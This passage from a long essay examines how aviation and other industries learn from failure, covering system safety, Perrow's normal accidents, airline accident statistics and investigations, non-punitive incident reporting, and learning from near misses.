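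People blamed most of those crashes on pilots, but the ballistic missiles that followed had no pilots and also kept exploding. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes the Atlas F, an early nuclear missile that the Air Force kept in underground silos. Within 18 months of the fleet of 71 entering service, four had exploded in their silos during tests. In one case, the designers of the silo's lift had calculated its counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, but had not considered that the missile would have to be lowered, still fuelled, after an exercise. The lift held until the last five feet, then dropped the missile, and the explosion widened the silo from 40 feet to about 100.

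The Air Force could in principle have repaired each fault, but the investigations found so many serious deficiencies that it was cheaper to retire the whole weapon and bring forward its successor, the Minuteman. Many of the faults lay in how parts fitted together, and nobody was assigned to check this because each designer was responsible only for the safety of his own part. It was also unacceptable to wait for the first accident with a nuclear weapon.

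The Air Force's missile division therefore issued a specification for "system safety" in 1962, and in 1969 the Defense Department adopted a standard for all the services. Engineers now had to list the ways a system could do harm while it was still being designed, and then remove or control them. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) gives an order of preference that dates from the 1962 specification. Designers should first try to eliminate the hazard through the design itself. If they can't, the next choice is a safety device, then a warning, and special procedures are the last resort.

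The handbook describes a case where this worked. A safety engineer studying a helicopter's radar found that a loss of voltage in one circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, without warning the pilot. He knew that two other types of aircraft used the same system, and the Air Force quickly banned all of them from certain low-level missions until engineers corrected the system.

The benefit of system safety is hard to measure because nobody can count the accidents it prevented. The handbook compares two Navy fighters. Material failures caused 9.52 accidents per 100,000 flying hours in the F-4, which had no formal safety programme, and 5.77 in the F-14, whose airframe had one. This comparison is weak evidence because, as the handbook warns, the aircraft also differed in technology, manufacturer and operating conditions.

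Another weakness of system safety is that analysts can guard only against hazards they think of. With fly-fix-fly, an accident can reveal a hazard that nobody imagined. In practice engineers need both methods, and the handbook's instructions include using lessons from earlier systems. But limiting the analysis to those lessons is a mistake. Leveson gives the example of a Titan rocket that left a military satellite in a useless orbit in 1999. The rocket and satellite had cost more than $1.2 billion. In its risk analysis, the launch team had considered only problems from previous launches. It rated the step that went wrong, preparing certain numbers for the software, as low risk because that step had never caused trouble before.

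Airlines kept fly-fix-fly, and Leveson thinks it suits them because airliner designs change slowly. When manufacturers introduced computerised controls and cockpit displays, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began making different kinds of mistakes. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) draws the same contrast between civil industries, which introduced new technology cautiously, and defence and space projects, which kept adopting unproven designs with little chance to learn from experience. American engineers tried patching ballistic missiles, which were a new technology, and gave it up. Decker overlooks this history when confidently predicting that engineers would test and patch flying saucers as they do aircraft.

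### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that even good analysis would fail in some industries. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that the danger comes from the combination of complexity and tight coupling. Complexity lets small faults interact in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee, and tight coupling means that events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow considered serious accidents inevitable, however rare, in a system with both features. Adding safety devices might not help, because they also add complexity. He thought society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

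The reliability bound helps explain why repair would achieve so little in such a system. A machine with 100 parts has 161,700 possible groups of three. If one group in a hundred is dangerous, N is 1,617, and larger groups add many more. Each dangerous combination occurs so rarely that removing it after an accident barely changes the total failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield mention the extreme case of a program with infinitely many infinitely small faults, where testing and correction would not change the failure rate at all.

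Perrow's critics reply that nobody has a good way to measure complexity or coupling, so people can end up classifying an industry by whether it has had a disaster. The theory is also hard to refute, because if a plant runs safely for 40 years, a supporter can say that its accident has yet to happen. And many disasters have had simple causes that somebody knew about. In one of the Atlas tests, managers carried on against the safety engineer's advice although the silo was full of oxygen, and the resulting fire destroyed the missile.

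From the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres are complex and hurried, yet have few serious accidents. The researchers credited the way people worked. Staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and treated small errors as signs of larger problems. In an emergency, the person who knew most took charge, whatever their rank. This explanation became known as high-reliability theory.

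Its evidence comes mostly from organisations that researchers chose because they were doing well. Without comparing them with similar organisations that had disasters, it is hard to know which habits made the difference. A clean record can also be misleading. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), found a worrying number of close calls, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted them better.

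Leveson objects to making reliability the goal. Her example is a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. The computer happened to receive a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after it had added a catalyst, when it was only beginning to increase the flow of cooling water. It left the controls as they were, so the flow stayed low, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component had worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have helped.

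Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system. She later developed this into a general theory in which accidents happen because nobody enforced a necessary limit on the system's behaviour, such as "never add catalyst unless the cooling water is flowing". Designers, managers and regulators all help to enforce such limits. Unlike Perrow, who takes complexity as given, she thinks designers choose it and can often avoid it. Critics can fairly answer that after an accident, people can always name a limit that somebody should have enforced. Naming it beforehand requires foresight, which Perrow thinks people lack in very complex systems.

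Control of nuclear weapons is a hard case for both of them. In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), Leveson wrote that in 50 years the command systems had produced a few false alarms but no losses. She gave most of the credit to very conservative engineering, and worried that the designers of the next generation would give in to the temptation to use newer, less trustworthy methods.

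## How airline accident rates fell

Airlines kept using fly-fix-fly, and their record is the best evidence that it can work. In 1959, at the start of the jet age, airline jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures. By 1969 they had fewer than five, according to *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Werfelman, 2025), which takes both figures from Boeing's records. In 2025 the rate was about 0.09, based on the three fatal accidents and 33.1 million departures in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026).

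### What the rates count

Statisticians usually calculate accident rates per departure rather than per mile, because most of the danger comes near the ground. Boeing estimates that cruising takes up 57 per cent of a typical 90-minute flight, but only 10 per cent of fatal accidents in 2016–2025 happened while cruising.

Boeing counts jets heavier than about 27 tonnes, except those built in China or the former Soviet Union, for which it lacks data. It counts an accident as fatal if anyone, including people on the ground, dies from it within 30 days. It excludes hijacking, sabotage and military attack. By this definition, these jets had 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures between 1959 and 2025.

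The rates for the first few years should be read with caution because so few jets were flying. According to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, jets made 1.8 million flights in 1965 and 35.2 million in 2025. A single crash adds 10 to the rate per million flights in a year with 100,000 flights, but added only 0.03 in 2025. Jets certainly became much safer in the 1960s, but the exact size of the drop means little. Comparisons between whole decades are more reliable. Boeing's fatal accident rate was 60 per cent lower in 2016–2025 than in the ten years before.

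Even the latest figures depend on which crashes are counted. The worst crash of 2025, Air India Flight 171, killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. Boeing and Airbus leave it out of their figures because investigators have not yet classified its cause. With the crash included, Boeing's rate for 2025 would be 0.12. Such omissions can last for years. Boeing only recently added an EgyptAir crash from 2016.

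The count by IATA, the airlines' trade association, includes the Air India crash and also covers turbine-powered propeller aircraft. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million. Eight of them were fatal, or 0.21 per million, and 394 people on board died, twice the five-year average. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, counted four fatal accidents, or 0.11 per million departures, in figures quoted by Human Progress. One bad crash can dominate a year's figures, so IATA also gives longer averages. It counted one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

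Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, thinks none of these counts measures what passengers care about, which is their chance of dying. A crash that kills one of 300 passengers and a crash that kills all 300 each count as one fatal accident. In *Measure for Measure*, Barnett (2007) recommends adding up the fraction of passengers who died in each accident and dividing by the number of flights. A crash with no survivors counts as 1, however full the aircraft was, and one that kills 15 of 250 passengers counts as 0.06. The result is the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight will die.

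The total number of accidents can be a very misleading measure of passengers' risk of dying. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, jet accidents on US domestic flights more than doubled, while accidents that killed over half the passengers became eight times rarer. Barnett also found that among major US airlines in 1990–1996, those with more non-fatal accidents tended to have lower death rates.

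### From wreckage to repair

Countries investigate crashes under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation. The country where the crash happened is responsible for the investigation, though it may delegate it to another country. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, the investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator. Independence matters because the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to the crash.

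Investigators first secure the wreckage and map where each piece fell, since parts that came off early often lie furthest back along the flight path. They look for two recorders built to survive a crash. One stores instrument readings and control movements, and the other stores cockpit sounds. By matching the recordings with radar tracks, radio calls and fracture marks on the metal, investigators can often reconstruct the last minutes of the flight second by second.

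The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative to the investigation. They know the aircraft best, but they may also have a manufacturer or an airline to defend. They can comment on the draft report, and the investigators should print any comment they reject as an appendix. If a crash attracts heightened public attention, the investigators should publish the basic facts within 30 days. The final report should follow within a year if possible, and otherwise they must publish a progress statement on each anniversary.

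The final report gives the facts, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board summarizes its conclusions in a statement of "probable cause". Annex 13 also calls for deeper contributing factors, which makes it harder for investigators to stop at the pilot's last mistake.

Airlines and manufacturers do not have to follow the recommendations, but a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can force them to act by issuing an airworthiness directive. This makes it illegal to fly the affected aircraft until mechanics have inspected or modified them. The regulator does not have to wait for the final report. In November 2025 an engine came off a UPS MD-11 cargo jet during take-off from Louisville, and 14 people died. The FAA grounded all MD-11s within days.

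The only purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent accidents. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires countries to keep any proceedings about blame or liability separate from it. One reason is that witnesses talk more freely to people who are not trying to convict them, which is also why aviation has confidential reporting. Another is that a court only has to decide whether somebody failed in a duty, while an investigator has to find out what would have prevented the crash, which may be a device that nobody had invented yet.

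Countries do not always keep this separation. After some recent crashes that officials suspected were deliberate, countries ended the safety investigation or transferred it to another organisation, and the final report was published late or not at all. ATC News reported in March 2026 that ICAO was changing Annex 13 in response.

### Flying into the ground

For decades, one of the deadliest kinds of accident was "controlled flight into terrain", in which the crew fly a working aircraft into the ground or the sea without realising how close it is. In 1972 an Eastern Air Lines crew near Miami were so busy with a landing-gear indicator that they did not notice the autopilot had disconnected. The jet descended slowly into the Everglades, and about a hundred people died.

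Some airlines responded by fitting a ground proximity warning system, which bounced radio waves off the ground directly below and sounded an alarm if, for example, the ground was approaching too fast. In 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain on its way into Washington. Before investigators had published their report, the FAA ordered every US airline to install the system, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Large passenger aircraft had been having about 3.5 fatal accidents of this kind a year. After the change they had two a year, according to *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*, from the US business-aviation association NBAA.

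The system could measure the ground only directly below the aircraft, so it gave little warning of a steep mountainside ahead. US airlines still had nine fatal accidents of this kind between 1987 and 2000, according to ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview*. In 1996 engineers introduced an enhanced version, which compares the aircraft's satellite position with a digital map of the world's terrain and can therefore detect terrain ahead. Ten years later, the FAA report *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter, 2006) found that no US-registered aeroplane with the enhanced system had flown into terrain.

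Airbus reports that over the last 20 years the share of flights by jets with terrain warning and modern navigation computers rose from 68 to 99 per cent, while the worldwide rate of fatal accidents in which pilots unintentionally flew a controllable jet into the ground fell by 94 per cent. Boeing lists 31 fatal accidents for 2016–2025, only one of which was of this kind.

Terrain warning works because a crew flying too low needs to know that the ground is close, whether they were distracted, misread a chart or made some other error. The device does not stop those errors, but it could prevent many accidents that began in different ways.

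The enhanced system also needed repair. Pilots' voluntary reports showed that it sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and that they were starting to take it less seriously. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), analysts worked out what was setting off the false alarms rather than turning down the system's sensitivity, which could have silenced real warnings too. The industry made two changes aimed at those conditions, and pilots reported fewer false alarms.

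### Air that falls out of a storm

Wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, was harder to deal with because nobody understood its most dangerous form. In a microburst, a column of cold air drops out of a storm and spreads outwards when it hits the ground. An aircraft flying through it first meets a headwind, which increases its lift, so the pilot may reduce power. Seconds later, sinking air and then a tailwind make the aircraft lose speed and height when it has little of either to spare.

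The meteorologist Ted Fujita developed the idea of the microburst while studying crashes, especially that of Eastern Flight 66 in New York in 1975. Researchers first recorded one on Doppler radar, which measures how fast the air is moving, in May 1978, according to AVweb's *Wind Shear*. Before then, an investigator could easily have blamed such a crash on poor flying, and retraining the pilots to fly more carefully would have left the real danger undiscovered.

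US airports first addressed wind shear by installing networks of wind sensors, with six sensors in one version and 11 to 32 in a later one. In 1985 Delta Flight 191 flew into a microburst at Dallas and 137 people died. Major airports later added Doppler radar, airlines had to train pilots to avoid and escape wind shear, and a new rule required airliners to carry detection equipment. The training may have helped at Denver on 11 July 1988, when four United flights in a row met microbursts on approach. All four crews broke off their approaches and later landed safely, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

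Wind shear killed 570 people in the US between 1970 and 1994, or about 23 a year, according to *Understanding and Detecting Wind Shear* by NCAR, a US centre for atmospheric research. NCAR also reports that the country then went more than 25 years without another airline crash from this cause. Comparing the two periods slightly overstates the improvement, because the first ends in the year of the last crash, but luck alone probably doesn't explain such a long gap.

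It is less clear how much each remedy contributed to the fall. NEXTOR (2004), a university research group, compared accident rates before and after each measure between 1982 and 2001. The measures overlapped, so the accident rates after radar was introduced, for instance, also reflect some of the benefit of training.

### A target of 80 per cent

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, in which 841 people died. A White House commission called for an 80 per cent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. To achieve this, government agencies, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who had taken part in the work, reported in AeroSafety World (2007) that the team had reduced the risk by 73 per cent.

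The team began with a list of past accidents and weighted each by its severity. By the measure ICAO describes, essentially Barnett's, accidents between 1987 and 2000 killed the equivalent of 43.9 full planeloads of people in about 118 million departures. More than half of that total came from crews losing control in flight.

Experts then traced the chain of events in well-documented accidents and proposed ways to break it. They produced 106 proposals for flight into terrain alone. They scored each proposal on how well it would work and whether airlines could afford it, and combined the best into a few projects. They also estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of each past accident, and tracked how far airlines had adopted it.

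Suppose, to simplify, that a past crash killed everyone on board, and that the experts thought a training course would have had a 40 per cent chance of preventing it. If half of all crews had now taken the course, the team could credit it with saving 0.2 planeloads of people (0.4 × 0.5). The team would then add up these credits across all the accidents and divide by the total planeloads lost to get the percentage reduction.

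The 73 per cent was therefore an estimate of how much less harm the old accidents would do if history repeated itself. The team was also scoring its remedies on accidents that had inspired many of them, which is like testing an AI model on its own training examples. The accidents that came afterwards are the nearest thing to a held-out test. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) gives 13.9 planeloads for those 23 years. That is 0.6 a year, compared with 3.1 a year in 1987–2000, a fall of about 80 per cent before any allowance for changes in traffic. (The year 2000 is in both periods.)

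Flying became safer by roughly as much as the team had estimated, but the improvement includes the effects of everything else that changed. The FAA, which puts the reduction at 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the team. The 73 per cent figure is also not directly comparable with the 80 per cent target. According to the GAO, which audits the US government, the FAA had aimed to reduce fatal accidents per million flight hours, regardless of how many people died in each. Barnett's arguments support the later measure, but the FAA had promised to improve the earlier one.

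### How much of the fall came from investigating crashes?

While investigators studied crashes, engines became more reliable, navigation improved and simulators let pilots practise emergencies too dangerous to rehearse in the air. Airlines also had a commercial reason to avoid crashes. Any of these factors could have reduced the accident rate even without the investigators' findings.

Newer aircraft have better safety records. Airbus divides jets into four generations, and in its latest ten-year averages the third had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and the fourth had 0.04. Boeing's figures show the same pattern across the first three series of the 737. The rate of crashes that destroyed the aircraft and killed someone was 0.87 per million departures for the original series, 0.27 for the second and 0.08 for the third. The 737 MAX, which followed, broke the pattern with two crashes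 soon after it entered service.

This doesn't settle the matter, because designers learn from crashes too. The computers on fourth-generation jets limit manoeuvres that could make pilots lose control, which caused the most deaths among US airlines in the Safety Team's data. Airbus credits the computers with a rate of loss-of-control accidents 91 per cent lower than in the third generation. Airbus has an interest in this comparison because its aircraft make 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights. Newer jets may also go to richer airlines, which can afford better training and fly to better airports.

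Comparing regions helps, since airlines everywhere can buy the same kinds of jet. Barnett calculated the risk of death per flight for each decade, leaving out criminal and terrorist acts:

| Period | Domestic flights in the developed world | Flights within the developing world |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–69 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1970–79 | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1980–89 | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 400,000 |
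| 1990–99 | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 2000–06 | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 2 million |

In the last period, flights within the developing world were 35 times as dangerous as domestic flights in rich countries. Their passengers faced about the same risk as domestic passengers in rich countries had faced in the 1960s and 1970s, on much older aircraft designs. Technology alone clearly wasn't enough, and something about how countries trained crews, maintained aircraft, ran airports and supervised airlines made a very large difference.

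A region can also improve quickly. In Boeing's data, airlines from western and central Africa had 14.7 fatal accidents per million departures in 2006–2015, compared with 0.17 in North and Central America and the Caribbean. The African airlines had no fatal accidents in the next ten years. They made only about half a million flights in that time, but at the old rate they would have had seven or eight fatal accidents. Stricter supervision or the closure of dangerous airlines seems a more likely cause of such a sharp change than better engines, though Boeing doesn't explain it.

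Barnett has since updated the work with Jan Reig Torra, using deaths per passenger boarding and including deliberate attacks. MIT News reported in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly halving every decade. The countries with the worst records are improving about as fast as the safest group, but their passengers were still 36.5 times as likely to die. Barnett suggests that technology, training and the work of regulators and investigators all contributed, but the study was not designed to separate their effects.

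Accident rates have fallen faster than repairing old faults would guarantee. Under Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, doubling the time in operation halves the worst possible failure rate. Jets made roughly half of all their departures since 1959 in the last 20 years, which would roughly halve the bound, but the risk per boarding fell about fivefold between 1998–2007 and 2018–2022. Airlines don't meet the bound's assumptions, because they keep buying new designs, but the comparison suggests that engineers were also keeping new faults out of aircraft in service.

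The best evidence for failure-driven correction comes from comparing particular kinds of accident. Better engines or stronger commercial pressure should make many kinds rarer at once, whereas terrain warning systems should mainly prevent flight into terrain. According to Airbus, the rate of fatal accidents from flight into terrain fell by 94 per cent over the last 20 years, and the rate from loss of control fell by 72 per cent. Running off the runway is still the main reason airlines lose jets, and only 18 per cent of the fleet has the newest system for preventing it. Accidents have fallen furthest where a targeted remedy is almost universal. Investigation probably caused much of the fall in flight into terrain and wind-shear crashes, but how much of the overall improvement it explains is uncertain.

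### Why crashes taught so much

Aviation met most of the six conditions unusually well. The about 30,000 jets in service belong to a few dozen types, so a fault in one aircraft is probably present in hundreds of others, and a single fix can protect them all. A crash leaves wreckage and recordings, and regulators can ground a fleet while investigators study them. A crash also destroys only one aircraft, or at worst two. The 645 fatal accidents in Boeing's records killed more than 30,000 people on board, but the industry survived every accident and could learn from each.

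Accident reports are less dependable than this record suggests. IATA complains that countries met their obligations on only 63 per cent of the reports due for accidents in 2019–2023. The share ranged from 81 per cent in Russia and neighbouring countries to 19 per cent in Africa. Some reports came late, some remained secret, and others had no clear recommendations.

Africa also has by far the highest accident rate, but elsewhere there is little sign that regions with better reporting have fewer accidents. Over the last five years, Russia and its neighbours averaged 2.26 accidents per million flights, while North Asia, which completed 67 per cent of its reports, averaged 0.18. The reports are still useful because airlines around the world fly the same types of aircraft, so when a country never publishes one, airlines everywhere lose the chance to learn from that crash.

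Aviation has also benefited from dealing with hazards that do not adapt to safety measures, such as microbursts and mountains. But people who interfere with satellite navigation can change their methods. IATA's members reported 193 per cent more cases of "spoofing", the broadcasting of false position signals, in 2025 than in 2023. Spoofing can undermine the enhanced terrain warning, one of aviation's most successful repairs, because the warning depends on knowing the aircraft's position.

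## Reporting without punishment, and whether organisations learn from near misses

Fatal crashes are now so rare that airlines have to learn mainly from flights that nearly went wrong. Those flights leave no wreckage, so investigators depend on pilots and controllers to report what happened, often including their own mistakes. The main US system for encouraging these reports grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which also led the FAA to require terrain warnings.

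On 1 December 1974 the flight was heading for Dulles airport, near Washington, when a controller cleared it for the approach. The captain took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, which was safe only closer to the airport. Further out, the minimum altitudes ranged from 3,000 to 3,700 feet, according to the aviation website Code7700. The aircraft hit a mountain and all 92 people on board died.

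About six weeks before TWA Flight 514 hit Mount Weather in 1974, another airline's crew made the same mistake approaching the same runway, but missed the mountain. Their airline learned of it through an anonymous reporting scheme and warned its own pilots, according to the official accident report quoted in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA — 92*. The warning did not reach TWA.

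The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA, which has no power over them. Anyone can write to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, including mechanics and cabin crew. Experienced pilots and controllers read the reports, sometimes phone the reporter for details, and then remove anything that could identify the people involved. NASA publishes the results and alerts the FAA or the industry to urgent hazards.

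US regulations forbid the FAA to use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, such as from radar, it will normally waive the penalty for anyone who reported the event to NASA within ten days, although it can still record the violation. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations, and does not apply if the event was an accident, involved a crime or showed that the person was not competent to fly. The person must also have had no violation in the previous five years.

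NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. These reports are good for discovering hazards but poor for estimating how common they are, because nobody knows what share of events people report.

### Who decides which mistakes to forgive

The limits on NASA's immunity are an example of a just culture, in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but can still be punished for recklessness or intent to harm. James Reason, the British psychologist who did most to popularise the idea, preferred it to the "no-blame" cultures of the 1990s. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), he objected that they did not deal with people who wilfully, and often repeatedly, did dangerous things. He wanted each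 organisation to begin by negotiating where unacceptable behaviour starts. He wrote that in aviation organisations that had tried this, only about 10 per cent of the actions that contributed to bad events were judged culpable, so people could report the rest without punishment.

Reason also proposed judging an unsafe act by asking in turn whether the person intended the harm, had taken drugs or alcohol, or knowingly broke a rule, and whether that rule was workable. If the answers don't settle the matter, the next step is his "substitution test", which is to consider whether an equally competent colleague might have made the same error in the same circumstances. Suppose a controller sends an aircraft onto an occupied runway. If other controllers say they would probably have done the same given what he could see and hear, blaming him is pointless, and managers should look at his equipment and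 workload.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has flown airliners, thinks that who decides what counts as reckless matters more than where they draw the line. In his book *Just Culture* (2007), he argued that calling an act reckless means judging that its risk was unreasonable, and that people usually make this judgement already knowing that the act ended badly. A prosecutor who has never worked in a control tower may see a crime in something that controllers do every day. In later work, Dekker has proposed that organisations start by asking who has been hurt, what they need and whose job it is to provide it.

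Reason's substitution test partly answers Dekker because it relies on the judgement of colleagues. But a company's agreement with its staff does not bind a court. A pilot deciding whether to report a mistake has to predict how readers of the report will judge it. If those readers might include a prosecutor or a journalist, a well-written definition of recklessness offers little reassurance.

### What happened when Denmark changed its law

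In 1997 a freedom of information request forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of its incident reports, which gave pilots and controllers reason to worry about journalists. By 1998 the authority was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* by Christensen (2007), one of the authority's directors. Controllers were also afraid to report losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. After the head of the controllers' association explained the problem on television in 2000, parliament took up the issue, and a new law came into force in August 2001.

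The law made reporting compulsory, and people who fail to report an incident can be fined. In return, anyone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing who made a report is also an offence. At Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, only the safety investigators see the names. They may tell management who a reporter is only if the case involves gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about the person's competence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). Most of the investigators still work as controllers, so people who know the job are the first to judge whether a case meets those conditions.

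Naviair's controllers filed 15 reports of losses of separation before the change and 40 to 50 after it, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. The famous comparison between 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the first year after it is misleading, because the 980 included many kinds of event that controllers had not previously reported. Reports from flight crews rose by more than 75 per cent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

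Denmark introduced the duty to report, the immunity and the secrecy together, and Naviair briefed its controllers extensively, so we can't tell from the figures which of these mattered most. The sharp fall in reporting after the 1997 disclosures suggests that secrecy mattered in its own right.

It is harder to tell whether the reports made flying safer. One encouraging sign concerns runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Many of the early reports described incursions, so the authority ran a safety campaign in late 2002. Its analysts found that the problem was mostly among leisure pilots at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Reported incursions by private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. The authority still received roughly 3,700 reports a year on all subjects, so the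 fall probably wasn't due to a general loss of interest in reporting. But private pilots may have lost interest while airline crews kept reporting.

### More reports or more errors?

Amy Edmondson came across the same ambiguity in hospitals, as she describes in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). For a team study of drug errors, she surveyed the staff of eight hospital units about their managers and how well they worked together. Medical investigators separately measured each unit's error rate, relying partly on what the staff told them. Edmondson expected the better-led units to make fewer errors, but they had higher rates of detected errors. These rates varied more than tenfold across the units.

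She suspected that the better units were just more willing to talk about errors. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, she checked this by having another researcher observe and interview the staff without telling him her results or her theory. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses told him that mistakes were normal and that the drugs were too toxic for anyone to keep quiet. In a more punitive unit, a nurse who had made a mistake said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old", Harvard Magazine reported.

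The study covered only eight units, and nobody knows how many errors each one really made. The better-led units could in principle have made more errors as well as reported more. But the study gives a good reason not to rank hospitals or AI companies by the number of failures they report, since the most honest could come last.

Hospitals have since built their own large reporting systems, with mixed results. One clear success involved potassium chloride, a common treatment that can stop the heart if injected undiluted. In the late 1990s the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reviewed reports of ten deaths from the drug. Eight patients had received the concentrate directly, mostly because staff mistook it for something else in similar packaging. The Commission advised hospitals to stop storing the concentrate on wards, which prevents the mix-up even when nurses are tired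 or hurried.

These systems miss most harm, though. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14 per cent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff had not thought they needed to report most of the others. Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in airlines and hospitals, argued in 2016 that health services had copied aviation's practice of collecting reports but neglected the investigations that make the reports useful. Naviair, by contrast, set up a department with six investigators, who must finish each investigation within ten weeks. They also tell the reporter what they found.

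### Which failures organisations learn from

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied whether US airlines learned from their accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. Airlines whose earlier failures had varied causes later had fewer accidents than airlines whose failures were all alike. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that managers look deeper when failures vary, but are tempted to settle for a simple answer, such as pilot error, when failures are similar. The benefit was mostly limited to airlines with specialised operations. Those with a broader range of operations learned more from other airlines and from general improvements in technology.

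Madsen and Desai (2010) found that failed launches improved space rocket makers' later record more than successful launches did, and that the lessons from failures lasted longer. The makers also learned more from large failures than from small ones, which weakens the hope that people will learn what they need from small early failures before the large ones arrive.

Near misses are smaller still, because nothing has visibly failed. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, compared each US airline with itself at different times between 1990 and 2007, so that lasting differences between airlines, such as size or the routes they fly, wouldn't distort the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that carried no clear warning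 of serious danger.

Some of the improvement after an airline's own accidents may be luck, since an ordinary year often follows an unusually bad one. But that wouldn't explain why airlines also improved after accidents at other airlines. Airlines learned only from types of near miss that had already caused accidents, according to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*. This is a serious limitation, because the main reason to study near misses is that they might reveal a danger before it kills anyone.

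A near miss can even make people more careless. In other research by Tinsley and Dillon, with Matthew Cronin, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that hadn't happened then underestimated the danger and took bigger risks (summarised by the researchers in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). People who see the same event as a disaster that almost happened are more likely to take precautions.

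In March 2000, the pilots of Southwest Flight 1455 made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California. The aircraft ran off the end, went through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Earlier approaches of this kind had ended safely, and each safe landing made them seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process normalization of deviance.

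Near misses still need interpretation, even when they are measured better. One month of surveillance at four American airports recorded no collisions between taxiing aircraft, but found 40 occasions when two aircraft were within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta, the busiest of the four, had 21 of them, but Memphis had more than three times Atlanta's rate relative to the number of times aircraft came near each other. Managers at either airport could take the figures as a warning, or as proof that their staff were skilled at moving aircraft close together.

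### Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided beside Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac that crossed beneath the approach to one of the runways. Even a helicopter that kept to the 200-foot limit and the east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a landing jet. The Army helicopter was flying at 278 feet. Its crew had told the controller that they could see the jet and would keep clear of it, a routine arrangement at the airport.

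The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then counted earlier close encounters between airliners and helicopters at the airport, in which the two came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Between October 2021 and December 2024, there were 15,214 such encounters, about 390 a month, and 944,179 commercial flight operations, according to Michigan Public (2025). In 85 of the 15,214 encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

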